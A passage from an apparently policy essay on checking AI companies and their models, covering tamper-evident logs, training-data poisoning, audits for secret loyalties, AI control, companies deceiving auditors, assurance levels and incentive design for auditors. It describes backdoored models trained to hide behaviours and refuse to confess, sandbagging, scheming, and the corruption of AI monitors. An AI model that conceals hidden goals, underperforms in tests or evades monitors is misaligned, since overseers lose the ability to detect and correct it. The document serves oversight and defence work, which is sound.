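| 1. Ana proposes prompt 12 | Entry 1 | 4c1e |
| 2. Ben rejects prompt 12 | Entry 2 and 4c1e | a97b |
| 3. An executive overrides Ben | Entry 3 and a97b | 03d8 |

If the executive later changes entry 2 to make it look as if Ben approved the prompt, the entry's fingerprint will no longer be a97b, so entry 3's fingerprint won't match either. Anyone who recalculates the chain will see the mismatch.

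An executive who controls the whole log can get around this by deleting entry 3 and recalculating everything after it. The new chain is consistent, so the only way to expose the deletion is to compare the chain with an old fingerprint that the executive could not replace. This means somebody else must already hold a copy of 03d8.

That person needs only the latest fingerprint, not the whole log. It covers everything before it, takes up almost no space and reveals nothing readable about the entries, so trade secrecy is a poor reason to withhold it. Davidson and colleagues recommend keeping fingerprints of the model's weights in several safe places. For a log to constrain the leadership, at least one of those places must be beyond the leadership's authority. A regulator or an outside auditor might qualify, but the company's security department would not. Publishing the fingerprint is stronger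 still, because nobody can recall every copy.

The outside holder also needs the right to demand the full log and recalculate its fingerprint, since fingerprints deter tampering only if someone checks them. The company's leaders can rewrite entries made since the last fingerprint was handed over without being caught, so they can alter up to a week of entries if the company hands one over weekly, but only up to an hour if it does so hourly.

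Even a perfect hash chain does not show that its entries are true or complete. Git, the software underlying GitHub, links its records with hashes, so anyone who had downloaded xAI's published prompts could detect whether that history was later rewritten. But the hashes could not reveal a prompt that xAI used and never published, like the missing text in July 2025. Preventing such omissions would require the servers to reject any prompt or model not in the log, and someone independent to confirm that they do.

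Outsiders can learn a lot from a log even when the operator announces nothing. An article in Lawfare describes the public edit records of Grokipedia, an online encyclopaedia that Grok helps write and edit. For the first few months, users who suggested a change typically got a decision in about three minutes. Outside researchers who charted the logs could see that the number of recorded decisions fell to almost zero around 24 April 2026.

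### Searching the training data

The next layer in the IAPS report is data auditing, the search for malicious material already in the training data. Companies filter the data, search for hidden messages and try to trace a model's behaviour back to particular examples. Insiders can study the filters and target the later stages of training, for example by corrupting ratings. The data in those stages is mostly private, and Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies check it less strictly.

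A filter for malicious training data has to be extremely accurate to help. Banerjee and Aarne base their estimate on an experiment in which 250 malicious documents, or about 287,000 tokens (short pieces of text), were enough to plant a backdoor. If a filter catches 99.9% of malicious material, an attacker needs a thousand times as much, or 287 million tokens. For a very large model trained on 100 trillion tokens, that is only 0.00029% of the data. If the filter catches 99%, the attacker needs only 0.000029%.

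The calculation assumes that the same number of documents would work on a much larger model than those in the experiment, which had at most 13 billion parameters. It also assumes that the filter never removes harmless text, but a real filter this strict would probably discard a lot of it and make the model worse. In some published attacks, the malicious data got past an AI judge even though the researchers had told it how the attack worked.

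### Auditing the finished model

The report's third layer is to examine the model. In a black-box audit, the auditor can only send the model requests and read its answers, while a white-box audit also allows inspection of the weights and the model's internal activity. Banerjee and Aarne consider black-box audits inadequate and want both kinds at every stage of training, with signed records of each version.

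In the best-known test of such audits, in 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model the objective of exploiting flaws in how training rewarded it, and trained it to conceal this. Four teams who did not know the objective then tried to find it. *AuditBench* (2026), by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, including Marks, reports that three succeeded. Davidson and colleagues report that only the teams with access to the training data found the objective, and that the other team could only query the model.

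The study involved one model and four teams, so chance or skill could explain part of the result. But the result fits the position paper's report that researchers have since trained narrow secret loyalties into openly available models, and that auditors who could only query those models missed the loyalties.

Sheshadri and colleagues ran a much larger test with an AI investigator instead of human teams. They trained 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to confess it. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. Another was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic while treating everyone else normally. The investigator, Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 model, questioned each version, then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and succeeded if any was right.

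The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts using ordinary conversation alone. This rose to 58% with the best tool, a black-box one that used a second AI model to write many varied prompts for the model under investigation. White-box tools helped with some models, but never as much as the best black-box ones. For the models hardest to audit, the success rate averaged 22% across all tools, and no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points.

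These results seem to contradict Banerjee and Aarne's preference for white-box audits, but the tools did not include the training data, which the successful teams had in 2025. Access to the data may matter more than access to the weights. A small AI investigator may also have used the white-box tools badly. Sheshadri and colleagues found that it often had the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion, and they expect more capable investigators to make this mistake less often.

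In the feedback example, the investigator rarely found the behaviour in ordinary conversation, and no white-box tool helped. A different tool made the model write what a user might say, and the imagined users kept claiming to work for Anthropic. With that clue, the investigator found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on the versions with the weaker training against confession. This supports Banerjee's point that a specific beneficiary gives auditors something to look for.

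Companies can detect an altered model more reliably when it makes no effort to hide. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's own audit on three models trained to sabotage the company openly and two harmless ones. A person working with an automated auditor identified all three saboteurs and accused neither harmless model. An insider who wanted a secret loyalty would presumably train the model to conceal it, so matching this result is a minimum standard for an audit.

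Davidson and colleagues propose giving auditors the training code and its history of changes as well as the data, because it may be easier to detect someone inserting a secret loyalty than to detect the loyalty itself. They prefer independent auditors, but if a company refuses to give outsiders full access, they suggest that an internal team do the deeper audit while outsiders do a more limited one. That arrangement works against a dishonest engineer, but it works less well when the suspect is the chief executive, because the internal team works for the chief executive.

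### Using a model that may be compromised

The last layer in the report, AI control, guards against problems that an audit may have missed. The operator restricts the model to narrow tasks, runs it in an isolated environment, monitors its actions and reads its intermediate reasoning for signs of bad intent. If the model misbehaves, the operator can withdraw it.

Monitoring after the fact works best when an attacker needs many bad actions to succeed. Davidson and colleagues point out that in a military system a single bad action may be enough. The monitor is also often another AI model, and an insider who can alter one model may be able to alter both. Banerjee and Aarne therefore suggest that governments buy models from several developers and have the models check one another's work, so that an insider at one company cannot corrupt the whole arrangement.

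All four layers cost money and slow down research, and Banerjee and Aarne doubt that market pressure alone will get companies to pay for them. They want the US government to write voluntary security standards and to organise exercises in which intelligence agencies attack companies' infrastructure while private specialists try to poison the companies' models. Davidson and colleagues propose a similar exercise in which a team tries to insert a secret loyalty. This would show whether the controls work against a senior insider, if the team has the same permissions as one.

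### Models that refuse orders

People have often stopped abuses by refusing to take part. Davidson and colleagues cite the "Saturday Night Massacre" of 1973, when senior US justice officials resigned rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating President Nixon. If AI systems replace the engineers who might refuse to build a secret loyalty into a model, that check disappears unless the AI systems also refuse.

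Davidson and colleagues recommend training models to refuse to help anyone insert a secret loyalty or get around a company's security. The rule has to be explicit because inserting a secret loyalty may not be illegal, so a model that only follows the law might help. They describe a company in which engineers ask for wider ethical limits but managers refuse because the limits would harm productivity, and the resulting model obeys any lawful order, including an order to insert a secret loyalty.

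A model's refusal could stop an executive who has no other way to do the work, or delay the project long enough for someone to read the logs. But a model usually has less information about the situation than an employee would, and a false explanation may get it to comply. Companies also keep unrestricted versions for research, and technical staff can often remove a model's restrictions with a little further training. Davidson and colleagues suggest that companies avoid making unrestricted versions, or require several people to approve each use and record what the user does.

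The company's leaders decide what the model should refuse, and they employ the people who train it. Before making an improper request, an executive could order an exception to the model's rules, which would then no longer require it to refuse. Training a model to resist any later change to its rules would be risky, because that could make it harder for the company to correct an honest mistake.

Others can hold part of that control. If a company publishes its rules for the model, people can more easily notice when a rule disappears. A government that buys the model can write the rules into its contract, which the company cannot change alone. Outside testers can check whether the model refuses orders that break the rules, but a secretly loyal model might refuse everyone except its beneficiary. The testers would have to make the model believe that the order came from the beneficiary. Since that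 could be an executive of the company that invited them, they would have to impersonate its executives as well as other people.

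## Companies that mislead outside auditors

An honest, competent outside auditor can still pass a dangerous AI system, because the company controls most of what the auditor sees. Even the simplest audit, in which the auditor sends requests to a model and checks its answers, depends on the company's good faith.

Suppose a fault affects 1% of a model's answers. Each random request has a 99% chance of missing it, so the chance that 300 requests turn it up at least once is

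1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

Rarer faults take more requests to find. If a fault affects one answer in 1,000, an auditor who sends 300 requests has only a 26% chance of finding it, and needs to send about 3,000 to get back to 95%.

This assumes that the auditor gets the same answers as everyone else. If the company recognises 90% of the auditor's requests and gives clean answers to them, a fault that normally affects 1% of answers appears in only 0.1% of those the auditor receives. The auditor could make up for this by sending ten times as many requests. But if the company recognises every request, perhaps because they all come from an account it set up for the audit, the auditor will never find the fault, however many requests it sends.

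### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen cheated US emissions tests with software installed in certain Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche diesels. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the software detected when a car was being tested and turned the full emissions controls on only during the test. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Yacobucci (2015), of the Congressional Research Service, reported that the company had admitted installing the software in nearly half a million US vehicles.

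More certification tests would have produced more clean results for Volkswagen. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that the scheme was discovered after researchers at West Virginia University, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation, analysed emissions from cars in use in 2014. Federal and Californian regulators demanded an explanation, and in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that the cars had a second calibration meant to run only during certification tests. The EPA then told manufacturers that it was adding checks for devices used to cheat emissions tests, according to Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen*.

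Online platforms can do something similar without special software. According to a 2025 Reuters report described in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026), Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators used to search its public ad library for scams. It then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted what it found. This made the regulators' searches look clean and let Meta avoid the cost of verifying advertisers systematically.

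### Audits that allow for cheating

Several research groups have tried to design audits that stay valid when the company cheats. Most of this work concerns yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to grant a loan, and a single measure of fairness, the gap between two groups' approval rates. If a bank approves 60% of men and 50% of women, the gap is 0.10.

In *Active Fairness Auditing*, Yan and Zhang (2022) consider a company that answers truthfully during the audit and changes its model afterwards. The new model must give the same answers to the auditor's questions, because the auditor could expose the change by asking them again. The auditor also knows what family of models the company uses. An audit is manipulation-proof to within ε if every model in that family that fits the recorded answers has a fairness gap within ε of the auditor's estimate.

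A random sample can give an auditor an accurate estimate without preventing the company from changing its decisions after the audit. Suppose a bank approves all 200 women who apply, and the auditor checks 100 of them. The bank can later reject the other 100, which halves the women's approval rate without contradicting any answer the auditor recorded.

Yan and Zhang show that an auditor can sometimes do better by choosing each question based on earlier answers, to rule out the models that would allow the largest change. The best such strategy takes too much computation to be practical. They also designed a faster randomised method, which needs more questions than the best strategy by a factor that grows slowly with the number of models in the family.

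Choosing audit questions carefully helps only if a model's answer about one applicant reveals something about its answers for others. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) proves that when a company's models can fit any pattern of answers, no strategy for choosing questions beats random sampling. In its experiments, more flexible models were also harder to audit robustly. Because modern models are very flexible, the researchers want regulators to be able to do more than send questions.

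Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much harm a company can do after such an audit. Let N be the number of people whose decisions the company could reverse to widen the gap, B the number of people the auditor can check, and s the size of the larger group. However well the auditor chooses whom to check, a company with a fully flexible model can widen the gap by at least

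(N − B) / s

For example, take 1,000 men and 1,000 women, half of each approved. The company could create a gap in approval rates by approving the 500 rejected men and rejecting the 500 approved women, which changes 1,000 decisions, so N is 1,000. The company can still create a gap of 0.8 if the auditor checks 200 people, or 0.2 if the auditor checks 800. In experiments with real models, which are less flexible, the damage was smaller but did not disappear.

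All three analyses assume that the company answers truthfully during the audit, which Volkswagen did not do. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) drops that assumption. In its model, the company sees all the auditor's questions at once and can answer them however it likes. The auditor has a set of cases whose correct answers came from another source, and concludes that the company is lying if its answers disagree with these too often.

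An auditor can try to catch a company that manipulates its answers by comparing them with a dataset. This defence provably fails if the company knows what is in the dataset, because it can then choose answers that look both fair and honest. A public dataset therefore gives no protection. A private one helps, but the auditor has to tolerate as many mistakes as an honest model would make, and the company can hide its lies within that allowance.

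In experiments with census records and photographs of celebrities, a company could hide a gap of 10 to 20 percentage points. When Garcia Bourrée and colleagues increased the audit from 100 cases to 5,000, the gap the company could hide shrank to zero for an easy task, telling whether someone in a photograph was smiling. In the other three cases they plotted, the company could still hide some of the gap even in the largest audits.

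A company may need very few lies. In an audit of 400 people split evenly between two groups, reducing the measured gap by 0.01 takes two false answers, as Godinot and colleagues calculate in their 2026 paper. To catch them, the auditor can plant questions with known answers ("canaries"), as crowdwork platforms do to vet raters. The answers might come from the public version of the service. If the company gives m false answers among n and cannot tell the k canaries from other questions, the chance of catching it is

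1 − (1 − m/n)^k

With two false answers among 400, five canaries catch the company 2.5% of the time and fifty catch it 22% of the time.

One proposal is to hide the auditor's choice of questions from the company. The two first agree on a large set of questions. The company answers all of them and gives the auditor a cryptographic fingerprint of its answers, so it cannot change them later. The auditor then reads a random selection using private information retrieval, which prevents the company from learning which answers were read. A dishonest company would have to falsify answers across the whole set to be confident of passing.

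One test of this used COMPAS, a dataset for studying predictions of reoffending, with a company that had to hide half of a racial gap to pass the audit. The number of false answers rose from 39 in an ordinary audit to 156, and the chance of catching the company with 50 canaries rose from 68% to 90%. In a dataset of hateful posts, where the smaller group made up only 8% of the cases, the chance rose only from 1.5% to 2.8%.

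These gains depend on how cautious the company is. Giving 156 false answers would make passing very likely, but a company willing to take more risk could give fewer. By the same formulas, about 78 would bring the gap in the whole set down to the permitted limit and give the company a roughly even chance of passing. The set is twice as large as the audit, so 78 is the same proportion as 39 was before, and the canaries are no more likely to expose the company. A regulator would need to make the consequences of failing an audit severe enough to deter companies from taking that risk.

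The proofs do not carry over directly to a chatbot, because its answers are open-ended and its dangers cannot be expressed as a single number. But there is still reason to look beyond a model's answers, because companies can recognise auditors and a chatbot is at least as flexible as the models that Godinot and colleagues found hardest to audit.

### Four levels of assurance

Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy, founded the non-profit AVERI to promote independent audits of leading AI companies. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) set out four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. They stress that the costs are very uncertain.

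| Level | Duration | Access | Cost | Readiness, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Requests to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents; key staff | $300,000–$600,000 | Achievable now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some access to models' internals; samples of training logs and data; computing records; full safety documents; staff in several departments | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
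| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, including their weights; training data; internal messages about safety; authority to examine anything | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, with significant investment |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs across the infrastructure and short-notice access to buildings and staff | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, with significant investment |

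At AAL-1, auditors run their own tests for dangerous capabilities, make a limited attempt to bypass the safeguards, and interview staff about how the company makes decisions. They can find dangers that standard tests reveal and glaring gaps between the company's policies and its documents. They take most of the company's statements at face value, so they cannot detect undisclosed models or any deliberate concealment.

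AAL-2 auditors repeat a sample of the company's own tests and compare its records of decisions with its stated policies. They also look for sandbagging, where a model performs worse in tests than it could. These checks can expose negligence and cherry-picked results. They would miss secret training runs, long-running concealment and sophisticated fraud, because the auditors assume that the company "is not actively deceiving them".

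A clean report at either of these levels is therefore evidence that a company is careful, but little evidence that it is honest. Brundage and colleagues nevertheless recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. This is a sensible start, because auditors can do this work now and carelessness is dangerous too. However, the public may conclude more from a clean report than the auditors could have known.

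AAL-3 is the first level at which audits address deliberate deception. Auditors monitor the company continuously, review major training runs and releases as they happen, and check how it uses its computing power. They should detect most concealment, including any undisclosed major training run. They could still miss deception that corrupts the monitoring itself, collusion among several parties, or chips altered before delivery. This level assumes that at least one auditor is honest and competent.

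AAL-4 assumes a company with ample resources that will take every opportunity to cheat. Several teams check its hardware, records and premises, and try to defeat their own verification methods. They should find even fairly small hidden training runs and secret copies of a model that lack safeguards. The company should be able to evade them only by using an entirely new method or exploiting an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography. Brundage and colleagues intend AAL-4 for uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China. When they wrote, they judged AAL-3 to be at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, so the dates in the table describe what investment might achieve.

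A company can also mislead an auditor without giving any false answers. Brundage and colleagues warn of "portfolio blindness", where an audit correctly finds that a company's main product is well controlled but misses a riskier model that only its staff use. A company that wanted a good report could steer the auditor towards its best-controlled product. It could also loosen a filter or give the model a new tool after the audit, which would make the findings out of date even though the model's weights hadn't changed.

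Auditing so far has mostly been at the bottom of the scale. Brundage and colleagues report early pilots of AAL-1, which Fortune (2026) described as similar to the external evaluations that AI companies already use. Brundage wrote in *The Launch of AVERI* that AVERI did not mainly intend to be an auditor but planned pilot projects.

Demand for audits may now grow faster than the methods for doing them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). Even the optimistic estimate for AAL-3 was 2027, so the first of these audits will probably have to assume that the companies are honest.

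### A claim about human oversight that lacked evidence

Some outside reviews examine a company's reasoning instead of its models. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a given setting. Google DeepMind published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, arguing that the model was unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues looked for weaknesses in this argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026).

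DeepMind argued that a scheming model would need a basic awareness of its own situation and the stealth of the most skilled humans to cause severe harm. It used tests to argue that Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities. It based the stealth requirement on the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. If that is true, a model under comparable oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so.

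DeepMind described its support for this claim as "threat modelling and examples". The reviewers found only a short paragraph, which asserted that oversight of employees had historically stopped all but the most skilled from sabotaging or taking over the company. They considered this an intuitive analogy without substantial evidence, and found no formal threat modelling, worked examples or case studies.

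They also offered two counter-examples in which a single change got past ordinary controls without any need for stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems and caused losses estimated at $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million.

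Knight Capital is the weaker example because its loss was below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm. The Knight Capital and CrowdStrike incidents were both accidents, while DeepMind's claim was about sabotage. But a saboteur with the same access could presumably have made the same change and called it a mistake, so CrowdStrike alone is enough to put the claim in doubt.

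The reviewers added that DeepMind had not specified what its oversight consisted of in practice. AI systems can act faster than employees, produce more than people can read, and all make the same mistake at once. The people who supervise them suffer from automation bias, time pressure and too many alerts.

Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months. They worked mainly from published documents, and DeepMind only clarified its main claim beforehand and had the chance to comment on a draft. They found gaps but no deception, and said the gaps reflected the state of the whole field. They could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had meant it only as research.

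A review like this is much more likely to reveal missing evidence than false evidence. A dishonest company could invent results, publish a more complete argument than DeepMind's, and look better in a review that only examines documents. DeepMind did release its tests, so other people can try to reproduce its results.

### Checks that do not rely on the company's word

To avoid being deceived, an auditor has to confirm that the audited model is the one people use. Brundage and colleagues suggest statistical signatures, which compare how two models tend to answer. An auditor might send the same request 400 times to the audited model and 400 times to the public service, from an ordinary customer's account. If one gives a certain answer 50% of the time and the other 60%, the difference is nearly three times what chance would typically produce. It could have an innocent cause, such as a different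 system prompt, but the company would have to explain it. The researchers in West Virginia did something similar when they analysed cars in use. The method works only while the company cannot identify the auditor's account.

A fingerprint of the model's weights would be more precise, but a dishonest company could make its own server report the approved model's fingerprint. Hardware attestation is meant to prevent this. The chip holds a secret key that its owner cannot read, and uses it to sign a statement of what software or model it has loaded. The auditor can check the signature without trusting the company. The auditor still has to trust the chip's manufacturer, as Godinot and colleagues point out about secure hardware in general.

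Someone could also tamper with the chips, so AAL-4 includes taking apart a random sample of them, which destroys them. If 1% of the chips are compromised, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one compromised chip, and the company cannot swap in a clean chip after the auditor has picked.

Attestation does not help with chips that the auditor doesn't know about or that run an undeclared model. Compute accounting is meant to address this by having auditors reconcile a company's computing capacity with its recorded use. A company with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If its records account for only 68 million, the other 4 million could have gone to a substantial training run. A dishonest company might label the run as customer traffic or rent chips under another name, so auditors also need samples of the underlying logs and some independent knowledge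 of what the company has bought. Brundage and colleagues call this accounting technically challenging and expect auditors at the lower levels to take companies' claims about computing on trust.

Surprise inspections make it harder for a company to hide misconduct before the auditor arrives. Suppose a secret training run lasts 60 days and any visit during that time would expose it. Four visits a year on random days would have a 51% chance of catching it, and ten would have an 83% chance. If the company had two months' notice of every visit, it could schedule the run around them.

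Using several audit teams helps if the same trick will not fool them all. Most of the benefit disappears if the teams share a weak point, such as a log supplied by the company, just as it does when two reviewers report to the same superior. Brundage and colleagues therefore want the teams at AAL-4 to have "no shared dependencies". They also want protected channels for employees to report what auditors have missed.

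Brundage and colleagues say that auditors should draw an adverse inference when a company denies access without adequate justification, as is established practice in financial auditing. Otherwise, a company with something to hide would do better by refusing access than by granting it.

### Cost, secrecy and security

Companies can object that audits cost too much. An audit costing $5 million a year would take 1% of revenue from a developer that brings in $500 million, which is a lot for a precaution but not prohibitive. A small company might not be able to afford that, but it is also less likely to need the highest levels of auditing. The DeepMind review shows that even about four person-months of work can turn up serious gaps. Companies may find it harder to find skilled auditors than to fund them, and who pays the auditors affects how independent they are.

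Delay is a more serious problem. Three months is a long time for a company under commercial pressure to release its next model, and Barrett and colleagues leave open whether a faster review is possible. Krywko observes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors check what changes slowly, such as governance, once or twice a year and monitor what changes quickly automatically. Findings would expire when the facts behind them changed. Auditors would not have to start again with every release, but they would have a permanent presence in the company.

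Trade secrecy is a legitimate concern, since auditors may also work for competitors, but there are ways to limit what auditors learn. They can work on the company's premises or on monitored computers, as advisers do when one company considers buying another. With private information retrieval, the auditor sees no more answers than in an ordinary audit. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) proposes a method in which the auditor never sees the model's prediction for any individual, which makes the model harder to copy.

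Companies can also use zero-knowledge proofs, which let them prove a statement about a model without revealing the model. Godinot and colleagues note that such cryptographic methods usually need the company's active cooperation and can take a lot of computing power.

An audit should keep the auditor's tests secret from the company as well as the company's secrets from the auditor. A company that can watch the tests could rig its system to pass them, as Volkswagen did when regulators tested its cars. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried an arrangement that protects both sides, using software from OpenMined and secure areas of Nvidia chips. Brundage and colleagues report that the trial covered only small systems that were not in commercial use.

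The security objection is the hardest to answer. Each additional person with access to a model's weights is someone a foreign state could bribe or whose login a thief could steal, and thieves have already taken AI research secrets from at least two leading companies. Giving each auditor access to only one part of the company limits what any of them can leak, but it also makes inconsistencies between the parts harder to notice, and deception is often discovered through such inconsistencies.

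A lead auditor could combine the others' findings without handling the most sensitive material, and auditors could test a model inside the company's secure systems without being able to copy it. These measures would reduce the extra risk but not remove it. The remaining risk may be a good reason to settle for AAL-1 when a model is low-risk, but it is a weaker reason with the most dangerous models, because a company that cannot safely admit a few vetted auditors may not be able to protect those models from its own staff either.

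## Auditors chosen and paid by the companies they audit

An auditor with full access may find a serious fault and still leave it out of the report, because a company that dislikes the report can hire someone else next year. This conflict of interest exists wherever companies choose and pay their own auditors. The clearest measurement of the damage comes from research on factory pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where researchers also tested a remedy.

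### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, heavily polluting plants in Gujarat have had to send the state's pollution regulator a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited in three seasons to measure pollutants in the plant's smoke and wastewater. As safeguards, the rules required audit teams to renew their certification every two years and barred firms from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row. An auditor who filed inaccurate reports could also lose its certification.

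Before starting the study reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) learned that regulators, auditors and plants all agreed the audit reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors were therefore probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

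The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. For two years, a randomly chosen half had to follow a new four-part system.

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
3. Independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later. Auditors knew the odds, but the visits were unannounced. A repeat measurement of this kind is called a back-check.
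4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other plants kept the old system. Late in the second year, the colleges took readings at a sample of those plants too, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups.

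Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine solids in boiler smoke, while back-checks showed that 59% did. Auditors placed 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, a range that contained only 19% of the back-checks. A reading in that range lets a plant pass without looking suspiciously clean. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant to be within the limit.

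The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Some cheating evidently continued, because auditors still put 39% of the particulate readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

Plants also polluted less under the new system. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than under the old system (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). Part of this difference comes from a few very high readings in the comparison group, and it falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap those readings. Most of the improvement was in water pollution at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed.

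The way the regulator penalized polluters probably explains this pattern. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where its inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution exceeded the limit by less than 50%, so only the worst polluters had much to fear from an honest report. If the regulator had ignored the reports, accurate audits would probably have changed very little.

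### The same auditors behaved differently

The new system paid better than the old one, so it might have just attracted more honest firms. Duflo and colleagues could check this because some firms worked under both systems at the same time, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year. Those firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new system than under the old one. The difference across all firms was 15 points.

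This comparison rules out the explanations that extra income or being studied by researchers made a firm more honest, since either should have improved its reports at all its plants. The result is less certain on a stricter measure, the gap between an auditor's reading and the back-check. On that measure, the same-firm estimate was smaller and could more easily be due to chance (p = 0.12).

The findings also suggest that vetting auditors for good character would have achieved little. Fitting intentions, meaning the wish to achieve the oversight's purpose, were not a fixed trait of these firms. The same firm could oversee one plant fairly well and another poorly, depending on who had hired it and whether anyone would check its work.

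The experiment cannot show which part of the new system helped most, because every plant in the treated group got the whole package. One clue is that reported pollution in that group jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, just as the accuracy bonus began. But no randomly chosen group got the other changes without the bonus, so something else might have caused the jump.

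Duflo and colleagues think the parts depend on one another. If auditors had only been paid more, they could have kept the extra money or passed some of it back to the plant. With back-checks alone, auditors would still have had a reason to be known for leniency, because plants could choose whom to hire. An auditor assigned at random but paid too little would still have skipped the measurements. A government that copied only the cheapest part could not count on the same result.

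By a tentative estimate, the new system cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300, mainly from cleaner air and water. The study lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that the back-checkers might eventually have colluded with the auditors.

### Making honesty pay better than a bribe

The economist Jean Tirole set out the general problem in a 1986 article, *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*. In his model, an agent does the work, and a supervisor watches the agent on behalf of a principal, such as a regulator or the public. In an audit, the company is the agent and the auditor is the supervisor.

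The agent knows whether its task is easy or hard, but the principal sees only the result. An agent with an easy task can therefore do little and blame the conditions. The supervisor sometimes finds proof that the task was easy, and can report it or hide it but cannot forge it. The agent gains money if the proof stays hidden, and will share some of it with the supervisor in return for hiding the proof. A secret agreement like this against the principal is called collusion.

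A contract prevents collusion if the supervisor always gains at least as much from reporting the truth as the agent would pay for silence. Tirole showed that the principal never does better with a contract that allows collusion than with one that prevents it. If the principal can foresee the bribe, it can pay the supervisor the same amount for the truth. Oversight then costs more than it would with an incorruptible supervisor. The principal can reduce this cost by giving the agent less to gain from hiding the truth, but this usually weakens the agent's incentive to work hard.

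Gujarat's auditors could do something that Tirole's supervisor cannot, which was to invent readings. Back-checks deal with this by adding a chance of getting caught. Suppose that passing a company that should fail earns the auditor a bribe worth 80, while an honest bad report earns a reward of 20. Back-checks catch a false pass 20% of the time, and the auditor then pays a penalty F but keeps the bribe. An auditor who cares only about the average payoff will be honest if

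80 − 0.2 × F ≤ 20

so F must be at least 300. In general, the penalty has to be at least the difference between the bribe and the reward, divided by the chance of detection. If the auditor also had to hand back the bribe when caught, 220 would be enough.

The bribe could be the profit on next year's contract rather than cash, and the company can withhold that profit without breaking any law. The penalty could be the loss of a licence rather than a fine.

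Many auditors could not pay a penalty of 300. Suppose the penalty can be no higher than 100, because that is all the auditor owns or all its licence is worth. A false pass then yields 80 − 20 = 60 on average, three times the reward for honesty. The principal can restore honesty by raising the reward to 60 or by back-checking 60% of audits. It could also make a false pass worth less to the company, so that the company would offer a bribe of no more than 40. For example, a bad report might lead to compulsory repairs instead of closure. But a milder consequence also gives the company less reason to avoid the fault.

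Now suppose the penalty is 300 but the back-checkers are corrupt. If half of them hide what they find, the real chance of detection is 10% and the penalty would have to be 600. But a larger penalty also gives the auditor more reason to bribe, because an auditor who faces a penalty of 300 would pay a back-checker up to 300 to keep quiet. If back-checkers accept 100, a false pass costs the auditor only 0.2 × 100 = 20 on average. The auditor again gains 60 by lying, and raising the official penalty makes no difference as long as back-checkers still accept 100.

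To prevent this, the principal would have to pay a back-checker at least 300 for exposing a false pass, and more if the company also contributes to the bribe. The auditor's penalty could fund that reward if the auditor can pay it. But a large reward for finding problems can tempt a back-checker to invent them. Gujarat avoided this temptation for auditors by basing their bonus on agreement with the back-checks rather than on high readings. The back-checkers had no business to protect at the plants they visited, because their colleges were certified to audit a different class of plant.

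### How AI evaluators depend on AI companies
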